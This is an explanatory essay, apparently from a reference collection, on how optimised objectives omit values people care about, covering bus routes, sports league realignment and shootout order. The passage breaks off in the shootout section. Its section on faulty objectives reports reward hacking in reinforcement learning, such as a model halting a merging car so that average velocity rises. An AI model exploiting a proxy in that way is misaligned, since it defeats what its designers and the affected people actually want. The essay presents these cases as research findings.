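# When a Metric Leaves Out What People Value: Optimised Objectives, Tradition and Resistance to Change

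## Objectives, proxies and the preferences they leave out

Mathematical optimisation is the search, usually by computer, for the option that scores best on a stated measure. Airlines use it to assign crews, cities to plan bus routes and sports leagues to draw up fixtures. It often improves the score, but the people affected sometimes object because the measure left out something they valued, such as an old rivalry, a human umpire or a familiar timetable. Sports leagues, a city's school system and an AI company have all faced such opposition. A few definitions are needed to distinguish the disputes in which the measure was wrong from those in which the objection was wrong.

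Suppose a town council wants to improve its only bus line, which runs from a housing estate to the railway station. The present route, through the market square and past the hospital, takes 34 minutes on average. A route along the bypass would take 26 minutes but miss the hospital. A route along the ring road would take 29 minutes and stop at the hospital.

A planner asks a computer to find the bus route with the shortest average journey time. Average journey time is then the *objective function*, the quantity, written as a formula, that a person or program tries to make as large or as small as possible. The council adds that the bus must stop at the hospital. This is a *constraint*, a condition that every acceptable solution must satisfy, however much it worsens the objective. The shortest possible average journey time is 26 minutes without the constraint and 29 minutes with it. The 3-minute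 difference is the *price of the constraint*, the amount by which the constraint worsens the best attainable value of the objective.

The council wants a bus service that is good for the town. Nobody can put that into a formula, so minutes serve as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that takes the place of what people actually want.

The program picks the ring road, so the bus no longer stops in the market square. The same dozen pensioners have ridden the ten o'clock bus there on market day for years, and they mind the change. Theirs is an *omitted preference*, which is something stakeholders care about that appears in neither the objective nor the constraints. (A *stakeholder* is anyone whom the decision affects and who has preferences about it, with or without a vote.) The ring road is five minutes faster than the old route, but the program would have picked it for a saving of one second,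 because it scores routes only by T.

Omissions are often harmless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems might cause catastrophes, points out that an incomplete specification is not necessarily unsafe, because the danger depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. If all three routes had run through the square, leaving the square out of the formula would have harmed no one.

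Careful designers try to catch omissions early. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, set out a procedure for translating what a designer wants into formulas. The designer lists everything a task should achieve and keeps asking why each item matters until only fundamental objectives remain. For a car journey, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction are both ways to minimise time, which is measured as trip duration in seconds. Passenger discomfort is harder to measure, and they use a satisfaction score. They assume that every fundamental objective has some measurable proxy, and they advise designers who can't find one to break the objective into more concrete parts. This advice is sensible for comfort, but it is less clear what the concrete parts of a market-day bus would be. The procedure also leaves out any preference that nobody listed at the start.

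### Three kinds of faulty objective, and a missing one

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) provide a standard vocabulary for bad objectives in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They study reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. They trained programs on nine deliberately faulty rewards in four simulated environments, then scored the programs' behaviour on the "true" reward that each faulty one stood for.

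Their three kinds of fault are easiest to see in a formula. Say that the town's real wishes for its bus line come to

U(r) = −a·T(r) − b·E(r) + c·M(r)

where T is journey time, E is exhaust emissions, M is whatever the market-square stop is worth to people, and a, b and c set how much each of them counts.

*Misweighting* occurs when an objective includes the right terms but gives them the wrong relative weights. If a planner sets b too low, the bus will be quick but dirty. Pan and colleagues give the example of a traffic reward that penalises acceleration too lightly and so gives too little weight to carbon emissions.

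An *ontological* error uses the wrong measure for the right goal. The planner might replace journey time with the average speed of the bus, which the bus can raise by skipping stops. In a simulation of cars merging onto a highway, Pan and colleagues replaced average commute time with average velocity. The larger neural networks learned to halt the merging car on the ramp. Cars on the main road, which were more numerous, then never had to slow down, so average velocity rose. But the passengers on the ramp were stuck, and the average commute got longer.

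In a *scope* error, the metric covers too small a domain, as when a planner counts only weekday commuters. A city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways may push congestion into local streets.

Five of the nine faulty rewards led to a drop in the true reward: one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors, and the single scope error. Getting the proportions slightly wrong may therefore be less harmful than the other two kinds of error, but the sample is small, and in the Atari game a misweighted reward did harm once the program had trained for long enough.

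The pensioners' complaint differs from these cases because the whole term c·M is missing. Mathematically, this is the same as misweighting with c set to zero, but the two cause different problems in practice. If a weight is too low, people already measure, report and argue about the quantity, and they can fix the problem by raising the weight. Nobody records a quantity whose term is missing, so no report shows it falling, and the first sign of the loss is usually a complaint.

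Pan and colleagues describe a simulated policymaker that sets social-distancing rules during an epidemic. Its reward covers public health and the economy but leaves out political cost. The larger model imposed restrictions early, while hospitals still showed few signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low, but in a real city it might have provoked unrest. Pan and colleagues classify the case as ontological error, which they define as using different measures of the same concept. But the reward contained no measure of political cost, and their scheme has no separate category for values that the reward omits.

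Other researchers classify the problem differently. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adds the mistake of rewarding something for its own sake when it matters only for what it leads to, as if the planner gave points for using the ring road because ring roads are usually quick. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) has a coarser division based on the remedy, in which designers can either change what earns reward or enforce constraints that they had left implicit. They could restore the market stop either way. If they gave it a weight in the formula, a large enough saving of time would outweigh it, whereas if they made it a constraint, like the hospital, the planner would have to keep it however much time skipping it would save.

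### The older literature on targets

Researchers in public administration described the problem long before anyone trained a neural network. In 1938 Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon reviewed ways of measuring police, libraries, parks and other city services. According to *holding accountability to account*, they concluded that numbers mostly did not suit these services, because each had several purposes that were hard to define and required difficult judgements to weigh. V. F. Ridgway's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* (1956) argued that employees read even a purely informational measure as a definition of what matters in the job. One of his examples, as summarised by James R. Martin, is a group of employment-office interviewers who were judged by the number of interviews they held, and who therefore interviewed fast and placed very few applicants. Steven Kerr described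 the same pattern in 1975 in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. It is now known as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England who formulated it that same year. In *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalls that the British demand for money had looked statistically stable, that the Bank used this finding to argue for lifting direct credit controls, and that the relationship broke down within a couple of years. Similar relationships failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and the worst failure was almost always in the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. For a conference in Australia, he turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote", which said that a statistical regularity collapses once a government relies on it for control. In 1976 the psychologist Donald Campbell extended the point to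 social statistics in general. One of his cases was a teaching contract in Texarkana that paid by test-score gains, under which the contractors taught pupils the answers to items on the final test. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) credits it to *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's paper on audit in British universities.

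*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. It overlaps with omission but is not the same. The employment interviewers raised their count without doing more of the work it stood for. In the bus example, nobody cheats and journeys really do get shorter, but the measure never covered what was lost, so even the most thorough audit of journey times would not find the loss. In *Goals Gone Wild*, the education writer Stephen Downes highlights a warning that is closer to the bus example, from a management paper of the same name: narrow goals can lead people to ignore aspects of performance that the goals do not specify.

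### Four reasons to oppose a change that scores better

*Resistance to change* is opposition to leaving the present arrangement, whatever the reason. The reason determines whether the council should redraw the route, pay somebody, wait, or restart the consultation. One angry letter may contain several reasons.

Some residents value the old route for its history. The market-day bus is an *institutional feature*, a lasting part of how an organisation or practice works, such as a division, rule, role or timetable. It has also become a *tradition*, a feature that people value partly because of its history and the relationships built on it. One test for this is whether these residents would still want the old bus back after the ring-road bus had run smoothly for five years. If so, the loss is a lasting one and the objective should have included it. Another test is to offer a substitute that matches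 the old bus in everything except its past. Residents who would happily take the substitute valued the old bus for its convenience, which a planner can measure.

Others object to the move itself. A carer has to rearrange her shifts, and the council has to reprint the timetables and move the shelters. These are *transition costs*, the one-off costs of changing arrangements, as distinct from the merits of either arrangement. The test is what a newcomer with nothing to rearrange would choose, or whether the objectors would agree if the council paid for the disruption. Because transition costs are temporary, disruption worth £20,000 is a good reason to turn down a saving of £1,000 a year but a poor reason to turn down £50,000 a year.

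Sometimes the new route feels wrong only because it is new. A trial period can show this if the council asks the same people before and after. The council can also imagine the change in reverse and ask whether anyone would campaign to send the bus through the square if it had always used the ring road. If nobody would, and transition costs do not explain the difference, the objection begins to look like *status quo bias*, an unjustified preference for an arrangement only because it is the present one. However, this second check is unfair to traditions, because a market-day bus that never ran has no history for anyone to value. The check is therefore of little use until the council has ruled out history as a reason for the objection.

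Finally, residents may distrust how the council decided. Perhaps they read about the plan in the newspaper after the vote, or suspect that the new route suits the owner of a retail park. The council can find out by asking whether they would accept the same route if it had come out of a consultation they thought fair. If they would, adjusting the formula will not help, because they object to the procedure.

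The five-year test is the most convenient of these and also the easiest to misread. People get used to losses as well as to improvements, and some of those who minded most will have moved away or died. If people still object after five years, that is good evidence of a lasting grievance, though the grievance may be distrust of the council. The end of the objections is weaker evidence that the grievance has ended, because the pensioners may have stopped asking for their bus but still miss it.

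### What tournament designers optimise

Sport is a convenient place to look for omitted preferences, because its rules are explicit and researchers have written down what they think a good competition should achieve. *Tournament design* (Devriesere, Csató and Goossens, 2024) reviews this work from the perspective of operational research, the branch of applied mathematics that helps organisations make decisions, and identifies four recurring criteria.

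*Efficacy* is a tournament's ability to reveal the true but hidden ranking of its participants. Researchers usually assume a strength for every team, simulate the tournament many times, and compare the results with the ranking implied by those strengths. In the Czech ice hockey league, for instance, Lahvička found that a play-off stage after the regular season cut the strongest team's average chance of winning the title from 48% to 39%.

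*Fairness* has no agreed definition. The review takes it mainly to mean equal treatment, which in a schedule means balancing rest days, travel distances and runs of home or away games across the teams.

*Attractiveness* concerns excitement. If the two teams in a match have strengths r₁ and r₂, the quality of the match is r₁ + r₂ and its competitive intensity is −|r₁ − r₂|, which peaks at zero when the teams are equally strong. A common measure of a match's importance to a team is the team's probability of taking a given prize if it wins the match, minus that probability if it loses.

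*Strategy-proofness* requires every participant to have an incentive to make a full effort in any situation the tournament can produce, so that no team ever gains by losing.

Tradition is not among the four, though Devriesere and colleagues acknowledge that traditions and the nature of the sport may play an even larger role in federations' decisions. European football leagues usually play round robins, in which every team meets every other, while tennis uses seeded knockouts. Such traditional formats can score poorly on the field's own measures. Scarf and Shi studied the 2004/05 English Premier League and calculated that 52% of matches from the season's midpoint on had no bearing on who would become champion. When Goossens and colleagues compared four formats for Belgian football, the existing double round robin scored rather poorly, and the league changed its format soon afterwards.

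If tradition belonged among the criteria, it would seem to fit best under attractiveness, since crowds enjoy a derby. But the formulas don't include it. A match between a team rated 1,600 and a team rated 1,550 has a quality of 3,150 and an intensity of −50, whether the teams are neighbours who have met every year for a century or clubs that have never played each other. A researcher could estimate a derby bonus from attendance figures, but that would capture only the part of a rivalry that affects ticket sales, and ticket sales would then be another proxy.

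The alternative is to treat tradition as a constraint, so that nobody has to measure its value. This is roughly what the review proposes when it recommends that operational research respect the particular conditions of each sport. But a constraint applies however much it worsens the objective, and not every tradition deserves that protection; the review also credits sports economists with debunking myths that have long shaped tournament design. A league can at least work out what keeping a rivalry requires, such as extra kilometres of travel, before it decides whether to keep it.

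## Sports leagues: minimising travel and breaking up rivalries

North America's four biggest professional sports leagues are Major League Baseball (MLB), the National Football League (NFL), the National Basketball Association (NBA) and the National Hockey League (NHL). Each sorts its teams into small groups called *divisions*, which it combines into two larger *conferences*. A team plays each opponent in its own division more often than it plays most other teams, so changing divisions affects how far the players fly and which opponents the fans come to know. Together, the four leagues redrew their divisions more than 25 times between 1967 and 2014. Several researchers have computed the arrangement with the least travel for each league. Comparing that arrangement with the league's own shows how many extra miles teams travel to preserve some old rivalries and baseball's even older split into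 two leagues.

### The realignment problem

Macdonald and Pulleyblank (2014), in *Realignment in the NHL, MLB, NFL, and NBA*, look for the assignment of teams to divisions that makes this sum as small as possible:

D = Σ d(i, j) · g(i, j)

Here i and j are any two teams, d(i, j) is the distance in miles between their home cities, and g(i, j) is the number of games that team i plays in team j's city during a season. Σ means the sum of the products for all pairs, counting each pair in both directions because each team visits the other.

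At that time, an NHL team visited each of its division rivals three times a season, every other team in its conference twice, and each team in the opposite conference 0.6 times on average. The Tampa Bay Lightning therefore played three games at the Florida Panthers, 180 miles away, which added 540 miles to D, and two in Boston, 1,184 miles away, which added 2,368. If Boston had been in Tampa Bay's division, each team would have visited the other once more, and each extra visit would have added 1,184 miles.

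D is itself a proxy for the distance teams actually travel. Teams string several away games together before flying home, but the league draws up its schedule only after settling the divisions, so nobody knows the actual flights when choosing them. Macdonald and Pulleyblank checked the formula against mileage from past seasons. It predicted each team's travel closely in hockey, baseball and football, and somewhat less well in basketball, where it overestimated the travel of five West Coast teams.

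There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to split 32 teams into eight divisions of four, too many to check one by one. Macdonald and Pulleyblank use the fact that a low-travel plan tends to have divisions that don't overlap on the map. Their program draws a straight line through two cities so that half the teams fall on each side, then keeps splitting each half until the divisions are the right size. For hockey this produced more than 100,000 candidate plans. They then used a slower exact method on several of the cases, and each time it confirmed that no plan beat their best candidate. A league that wants to keep two rivals together can discard every plan that separates them and choose the one with the least travel from the rest, accepting any extra miles this adds.

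### What tradition costs in miles

In hockey, keeping rivals together adds very little travel. The shortest plan with six divisions totalled 1,155,391 miles a season, but it separated Philadelphia from Pittsburgh and put the two Florida teams in different conferences. Macdonald and Pulleyblank then required five groups of rivals to stay together: the two Florida teams, the two Pennsylvania teams, the three around New York City, Calgary with Edmonton, and Anaheim with Los Angeles. The total rose by 1,139 miles, or 0.1%, which is about 38 miles per team a season.

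The NHL's actual arrangement in 2011–12 was 29,732 miles longer than the shortest, so those rivalries could explain less than 4% of the excess. Much of the rest arose because the Atlanta Thrashers had just moved to Winnipeg, in the middle of Canada, but were still playing in the Southeast Division.

Baseball is very different, because almost all of its excess travel comes from the split between its two conferences, the American League and the National League. They began as separate organisations, came to an agreement in 1903 and ran semi-independently for decades afterwards, and each has teams from coast to coast. The existing plan came to 991,653 miles, 159,393 more than the shortest plan. When Macdonald and Pulleyblank required every team to stay in its present league, 157,774 of those excess miles, about 99%, remained. The best plan under that restriction exchanged Atlanta with Pittsburgh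 and Cleveland with Tampa Bay, saving 1,619 miles across 30 teams. Under the shortest plan, Seattle alone would have saved about 9,000 miles.

(Their abstract puts the possible reduction in baseball and football at about 20%. That is roughly how much longer the existing plans were than the best ones. As a share of existing travel, the savings are 16% in baseball and 18% in football.)

The more often baseball teams play opponents from the other league, the less travel a redrawn map can save, so a figure from the early 2010s should not be applied to a different schedule. Macdonald and Pulleyblank calculated how much extra travel comes from keeping the two leagues intact. They did not calculate, as they had for hockey, how much would come from keeping only a chosen list of rivals together.

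### Pricing football's rivalries one at a time

The NFL added Houston as its 32nd team in 2002 and reorganised into eight divisions of four. Mitchell (2003), in *Realignment in the National Football League*, asked how far this alignment was from the one with the shortest total distance. He summed the distances between teams in the same division, a simpler objective than D that does not count games. He then added the league's apparent wishes one at a time.

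| Condition added | Shortest possible sum (km) | Increase (km) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27,957 | – |
| The two conferences as the NFL set them | 41,152 | 13,195 |
| Dallas and Washington share a division | 45,359 | 4,208 |
| Buffalo, Miami, New England and the New York Jets share a division | 49,689 | 4,330 |
| Chicago, Detroit, Green Bay and Minnesota share a division | 50,480 | 791 |

(One increase is a kilometre out because of rounding.)

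With the last condition added, the program returned exactly the arrangement that the NFL had chosen. The conferences account for about 59% of the excess distance and the three groups of rivals for the rest. Keeping the four northern teams together adds little distance because they are fairly close to each other, and without that condition the program would only have swapped Minnesota for St. Louis. Keeping Dallas and Washington together adds five times as much, even though they are only one pair.

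The three rivalry conditions add about the same distance whether or not the conferences are imposed first, although order can matter in calculations of this kind. Without any conferences, they raise the shortest sum by 9,169 km, to 37,126 km. When they are imposed after the conferences, they add 9,328 km.

Mitchell's counts imply that about 9 million arrangements met all his conditions, and the NFL had picked the one with the shortest total distance. Enough conditions would make any arrangement look optimal, but with so many alternatives left, the match is good evidence that the league fixed a few relationships and then tried to keep distances down. However, it moved Seattle to the other conference to balance the two, when moving Kansas City instead would have cut the total by 4.3%.

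The percentages in this literature are easy to confuse. The NFL's plan was 80% longer than the shortest, so the shortest plan would have saved 45%. If the conferences stay as the league set them, the possible saving falls to 18%. In the 2024 manuscript *Optimal Sports League Realignment*, Brixius credits Mitchell with the 18% figure but leaves out the condition about conferences. For 2002, he calculates that the league's plan was 82% longer than the shortest, close to Mitchell's 80%.

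### Why the percentages differ between studies

Brixius also adds up distances within divisions, and his gaps are much larger than those for total travel. A league with only two kinds of opponent shows why. Suppose that division rivals play each other p times a season and all other pairs play q times. Let W be the sum of distances between teams in the same division and A the sum over all pairs in the league, counting each pair once. Then

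D = p·W + q·(A − W) = q·A + (p − q)·W

The term q·A is the same however the league draws its divisions, because every team has to visit the distant cities anyway, so only the term with W can change. If q = 2, p = 6 and A = 100,000 miles, and W is 10,000 miles in the best plan and 15,000 in the league's, the league's plan has 50% more distance within divisions, but D rises only from 240,000 to 260,000 miles, or about 8%. In real leagues, teams also play conference opponents more often than teams outside the conference, which adds another term, so the plan with the smallest W may not have the smallest D.

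| League | Excess in total travel (Macdonald and Pulleyblank) | Excess within divisions, 2023 (Brixius) | Share of the 2023 excess due to fixed conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLB | 19% | 46% | 96% |
| NFL | 21% | 57% | 54% |
| NHL | 3% | 7% | 0% |
| NBA | 0.01% | 3% | 0% |

The last column follows from Brixius's separate results for each conference. In hockey and basketball, which both divide their teams into East and West, the shortest plans for the two conferences add up exactly to the shortest plan for the whole league, so no team would need to change conferences. Baseball's 96% is close to the 99% from total travel, although the two studies used different objectives and data a decade apart.

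Brixius offers two ways to protect what a distance formula leaves out. One is to require particular teams to share a division. His example is the Dallas Cowboys and the New York Giants, who have been in the same division since 1961 despite the distance between them. Without such a requirement, a program that minimises distance would separate them.

The other is a *stability constraint*. Let x(t, i, j) equal 1 if the new plan puts team t in division i of conference j, and 0 if it doesn't. The constraint is

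Σ x(t, i, j) ≥ c

where the sum runs only over the places that teams occupy now. It therefore counts the teams that stay put, and a league of N teams can move at most N − c of them. Brixius also turns the problem round and looks for the fewest moves that bring distance below a chosen limit.

A cap on moves is a reasonable stand-in for transition costs and a general wish to avoid disruption, but it protects rivalries badly. If the NFL moved New York, Philadelphia and Washington out of Dallas's division, Dallas would not count as having moved, even though it would have lost every opponent it had there. If all four teams moved together to a division with a different name, the formula would count four moves, even though their rivalries would be intact. Dallas fans value the relationships between teams, which only the pairwise condition takes into account.

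### The hockey plan that the players refused

After the Winnipeg move, the NHL's Board of Governors approved a plan in December 2011 for four conferences, two with seven teams and two with eight. Every team would visit every other at least once a season, and the first two rounds of the playoffs would be played within each conference. The league argued that star players would appear in every city and that conference rivalries would grow fiercer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With players' union objecting, NHL realignment plan is shelved* (2012).

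The labour agreement required the consent of the players' union, which the union withheld when the league's deadline came on 6 January 2012. Its director, Donald Fehr, said that players feared longer and harder trips and thought the playoff places unfair (NBC Sports, *NHLPA head Donald Fehr's statement on realignment issue*, 2012). Four teams would qualify from each conference, so if all teams were equally good, each would have a 57% chance in a conference of seven and a 50% chance in a conference of eight. The union had asked for a sample schedule showing each team's travel, but the league had replied that it could not supply one. Fehr added that the league would not discuss limits on long road trips or border crossings. The Winnipeg player Ron Hainsey said it was hard to consent to a schedule without knowing what it looked like (Associated Press, 2012).

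The league's deputy commissioner, Bill Daly, called the refusal unreasonable. In the statement carried by Arena Digest, he said that an overwhelming majority of the clubs had voted for the plan and that fans widely supported it. UPI (2012) reported him as saying that the league had spent almost four weeks trying to satisfy the union and now had to abandon the plan for the following season because it was late starting on the schedule.

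The players' concern about travel was justified. Macdonald and Pulleyblank estimate that the plan required 1,212,740 miles, 27,617 more than the arrangement it was meant to replace. The four-conference format caused about two thirds of the increase, since even the best plan in that format would have required 1,203,918 miles. The remaining 8,822 miles came from how the league had grouped the cities. Keeping old rivals together in the four-conference format added only 354 miles, so it does not explain the increase. An earlier version of the paper showed longer trips for most teams, including the West Coast and Florida teams that already travelled furthest. However, that version also gave a higher total for the plan, so its team-by-team figures may have overstated the extra travel.

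The owners were willing to accept more travel for a more attractive competition. The players, who would have to do the travelling, asked for better information and a fairer playoff. Neither group was defending tradition. Despite the players' concerns, the NHL was playing in four groups of seven or eight teams by 2014.

### Whether a gap reveals a preference

In *Fairness, Travel, and Market Potential*, Hassanzadeh, Davari and Goossens (2025, revised 2026) improve on D by letting teams combine away games into road trips. Averaged over four seasons, their measure had a correlation of 0.90 with teams' reconstructed travel, against 0.67 for a measure that sends every team home after every game. The NBA's present arrangement comes to about 958,513 miles a year, 0.1% more than the 957,580 miles of the best arrangement they found. They take this as a sign that low travel is a primary aim of the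 league. It seems natural to conclude, likewise, that a league whose map is far from the shortest one cares about something else.

The schedule provides another explanation. An NBA team plays each division rival 4 times a season, each other team in its conference 3.6 times on average, and each team in the other conference twice. In the formula above, p is barely larger than q for two teams in the same conference, so once the league has split East from West, almost any set of divisions would give nearly the same total. A league might also make that split to keep games in convenient time zones for television. Brixius's 3% gap within divisions is better evidence that the NBA groups neighbours together, but the league might do so to encourage regional rivalries.

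The purpose of the study is to plan for two new teams. It examines 15 pairs of candidate cities, and the estimates for a 32-team league with four divisions in each conference run from 985,214 miles with Las Vegas and Tampa to 1,082,543 with Vancouver and Montreal. Because the lowest total can leave a few teams with very long journeys, Hassanzadeh and colleagues also use a fairness rule named after the economists Kalai and Smorodinsky. Each team has a reference distance B, an ideal distance r* that it would travel if it could choose its opponents for its own convenience, and an actual distance r under the plan. The rule makes the smallest value of

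(B − r) / (B − r*)

as large as possible, so that the team with the least improvement gets as much as it can. In the present 30-team league this raises the smallest value from 0.525 to 0.537 and adds 0.31% to total travel, compared with the shortest plan.

Their one safeguard for the quality of opponents requires every existing team to keep at least 80% of its present exposure to valuable franchises, which they calculate by multiplying each opponent's market value by the number of games against it. This protects a team's access to lucrative visitors but treats two opponents of equal value as interchangeable, even if one is a long-standing rival. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list limitations concerning dates, arenas, fatigue, revenue and the quality of their solutions, but not rivalries.

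Large gaps are just as hard to interpret, because they can shrink without anyone changing their mind about rivalries. The NFL's excess within divisions fell from 82% in 2002 to 57% in 2023, a relative fall of about 30%, although the league did not realign in between. Several teams had moved, including the Rams, who left St. Louis for Los Angeles, much nearer to their division rivals in San Francisco and Arizona.

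Chance and inertia can also keep a league's divisions from minimising travel. When the NFL merged with a competing league in 1970, the owners settled the divisions of one conference by picking one of five plans at random, according to The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper. Thirty years later, the owners were defending groupings that had survived from that period as historic rivalries. People can come to value an opponent that a draw gave them, but the random choice means that the league never weighed those rivalries against travel distance when it created the divisions.

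Money and bargaining also played a part in 2002. Arizona Cardinals owner Bill Bidwill fought to stay in a division with Dallas. Deseret News' *NFL owners approve realignment in 2002* reported that Dallas was the only visiting team that filled his stadium. He gave way when the league changed its exhibition format and the owner of Dallas said he would be glad to play Arizona in an exhibition game every year. He accepted this substitute, which suggests that he mainly wanted the ticket sales.

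Other owners and officials did not want to keep the old divisions. Jacksonville's owner, Wayne Weaver, wanted to redraw them from scratch. Kouvaris (2001), in *Realignment*, a local sports column, agreed with him and complained that the owners had chosen the "old" rivalries instead. Tampa Bay had spent years in a division with Green Bay, Minnesota, Chicago and Detroit. McKay, a Tampa Bay official, said in Deseret News' *Realignment ushers in intriguing NFL year* that the trips were short for those four teams, but "for us, it was always a journey", and he was happy to leave. The northern rivalry added little to the league's total travel, but before 2002 much of the travel required by sharing the division fell to Tampa Bay.

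Mitchell's exact match and reports of what the owners wanted show that the NFL's gap partly reflects a preference for old rivals. The size of the gap alone would not have been enough evidence.

### Baseball's proposal for an East and a West

Baseball may soon have to decide whether its two leagues are worth the miles. The commissioner, Rob Manfred, wants to add two teams, for a total of 32. In September 2026 he said he would prefer one city in the east and one in the west, chosen before he retires in 2029, as reported by Kostka (2026), in *Where should MLB add expansion teams?*

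Expansion would force the league to redraw its divisions, and Manfred wants to do so by geography. In a radio interview in January 2026, quoted in Fox News' *MLB commissioner Rob Manfred teases major moves he wants to accomplish*, he said that this would lighten the load on players, who play 162 games in 186 days. He expected eight divisions of four teams, split into eastern and western halves that would each send a team to the final, the World Series. He also had television in mind, because a playoff game that starts at ten at night in New York is a problem for the league, but fills the best evening slot on the West Coast when both teams are western. CBS Sports' *Yankees and Mets in the same division?* took the interview to mean that he likes the idea of replacing the American and National Leagues with East and West leagues.

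Earlier attempts at similar changes made little progress. In 1997 the league considered a very controversial plan for four geographical divisions in which several teams would have changed leagues, but the owners let only one team move. In 2010 it considered a "floating" arrangement, under which teams could have changed division from year to year according to their payrolls and plans to contend.

Manfred said in May 2026 that geographic realignment "promotes rivalries, reduces travel", according to Awful Announcing's *Rob Manfred* (2026). Brixius's shortest plan for the 30 teams of 2023 partly supports the claim about rivalries. It keeps the New York Yankees with Boston, the Los Angeles Dodgers with San Francisco, and the Chicago Cubs with St. Louis, because these opponents are fairly near each other. But it would break up other pairings, including Atlanta's with the New York Mets and Philadelphia.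 The main loss would be the two leagues themselves, and Macdonald and Pulleyblank's figures suggest that baseball can't get most of the travel saving without giving them up.

His plan also makes an exception to geography by keeping the two teams in each of New York, Chicago and Los Angeles in separate divisions. This adds travel, because each team then has a more distant team in its division instead of its neighbour. The increase is probably small, since Mitchell found that his football plan could keep the two New York teams apart with little extra travel.

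This exception annoyed a Chicago White Sox supporter, who wrote *Rob Manfred's realignment plan is a missed opportunity* for Southside Showdown. He wants the White Sox in a division with the Cubs. The two teams have met regularly only since 1997, and because they play in opposite leagues, he hardly cares about the Cubs and sees the White Sox's present division opponents as much bigger rivals. In Brixius's plan, the White Sox would lose all four of those division opponents and gain the Cubs. He is only one fan, and a supporter whose favourite rivalry depends on the old leagues might feel differently. But his account supports Manfred's view that frequent games with something at stake can create a rivalry, which would make part of the loss temporary.

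The players' answer is harder to find. Kostka asked members of the Baltimore Orioles about expansion, but the question was where the new teams should go. According to *From League Expansion to Shorter Season*, published by the less reliable outlet EssentiallySports, the union and the league both stand to gain from expansion and are unlikely to fight over it. The owners have also proposed cutting the season to 154 games with a weekly day off, which would give tired players some relief without moving anyone to a different league.

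For now, the players and owners are arguing about pay. Talks on a new labour agreement broke down over the owners' demand for a salary cap (WPXI, *MLB says it is locking out players*), and the lockout began on 2 December 2026 (MLB, *Without agreement on new CBA, MLB commences lockout*, 2026). Expansion has to wait for that agreement, and the players can't work out how far they would travel until the league has chosen the two cities and drawn an official map.

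## Penalty shootouts: a fairer kicking order that football refused

In 2017 football's rule-makers began testing a new order of kicks for penalty shootouts, designed to remove an advantage for the team that kicks first. The change would not have made anyone travel further or broken up a rivalry, but the rule-makers dropped it within two years because they found it too complicated. The largest study of shootouts has since found that kicking first gives almost no advantage.

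### Two kicking orders

A knockout match must have a winner, so teams that are level after 90 minutes and 30 minutes of extra time usually hold a *penalty shootout*. Five players from each team take one shot each from 11 metres, with only the goalkeeper to beat, and the team with more goals wins. If the scores are still level, the shootout goes to *sudden death*, in which each team takes one more kick, repeating until one scores and the other misses. The referee tosses a coin before the shootout. Until 2003 the team that won the toss had to kick first, but since then it has been able to choose whether to kick first or second.

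Shootouts themselves began as a fairness reform. In 1968 Italy reached the final of the European Championship because its captain won a coin toss against the Soviet Union, and within a few years competitions had largely replaced coin tosses with penalties.

In the usual order, ABAB, team A starts the shootout and kicks before team B in every pair of kicks. In the alternative, ABBA, the teams take turns kicking first in each pair. Tennis players serve in the same order in a tie-break.

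Kicking second might be harder because about three quarters of penalties go in, so team B's player usually kicks with his team a goal behind. Late in the shootout, a miss may then lose the match. In sudden death, a miss by B ends the match if A has just scored, but a miss by A never does, because B still has to kick. Van Ours and van Tuijl (2026), in *Performing under Pressure*, found that in 262 Dutch cup shootouts, a miss would have meant immediate defeat on 18% of the second team's kicks but only 5% of the first team's.

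### A sudden-death example

Csató and Petróczy (2022), in *Fairness in penalty shootouts*, put this pressure into a simple model. Two equally good teams face each other. A kicker scores with probability 3/4 if his team is level or ahead, but only 2/3 if it is behind. One pair of sudden-death kicks, with A starting, can end in three ways:

- A scores and B misses, with probability 3/4 × 1/3 = 4/16, and A wins.
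- A misses and B scores, with probability 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, and B wins. (B's kicker is not behind here, so he scores with probability 3/4.)
- Both score or both miss, with probability 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 9/16, and the teams take another pair.

Let W be the probability that A, the team that starts sudden death, goes on to win. Under ABAB, a tied pair puts A back exactly where it began, so

W = 4/16 + (9/16)·W

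which gives W = 4/7, or 57.1%. Under ABBA, B starts the next pair. A is now in the position that B was in before, and its chance of winning from there is 1 − W, so

W = 4/16 + (9/16)·(1 − W)

which gives W = 13/25, or 52.0%.

Under ABBA, A's chance of winning is still above 50% because A gets the better position first, and in 7 cases out of 16 the match ends before B can start a pair. Over a full shootout, with five kicks each before sudden death, A's chance stays at 57.1% under ABAB and falls to 51.2% under ABBA. Repeating the longer pattern ABBA BAAB would lower it to 50.7%.

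Even if kickers who are behind felt no extra pressure and scored as often as everyone else, ABBA would not make shootouts less fair, because both orders would give each team exactly a 50% chance of winning. Other remedies carry more risk. *Fairer Shootouts in Soccer* (Brams, Ismail and Kilgour, 2023) proposes that the first team should need five goals and the second only four. This balances the teams if the first scores 75% of its kicks and the second 60%, but it favours the second team if both score 75%.

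### The trial of 2017 and 2018

The International Football Association Board (IFAB) writes the laws of football. Its members are FIFA, the sport's world governing body, and the four British football associations. In March 2017 it announced that it wanted to test ABBA, citing research that the team kicking first had a 60% chance of winning, according to SBS's *Football to trial penalty shootouts modelled on tennis tiebreakers*. Stewart Regan, the head of the Scottish association, said that ABBA "could remove that statistical bias". IFAB (2017) was more cautious in its circular inviting national associations to take part, which referred to "some evidence" of an unfair advantage and called the extra pressure on the second kicker a hypothesis.

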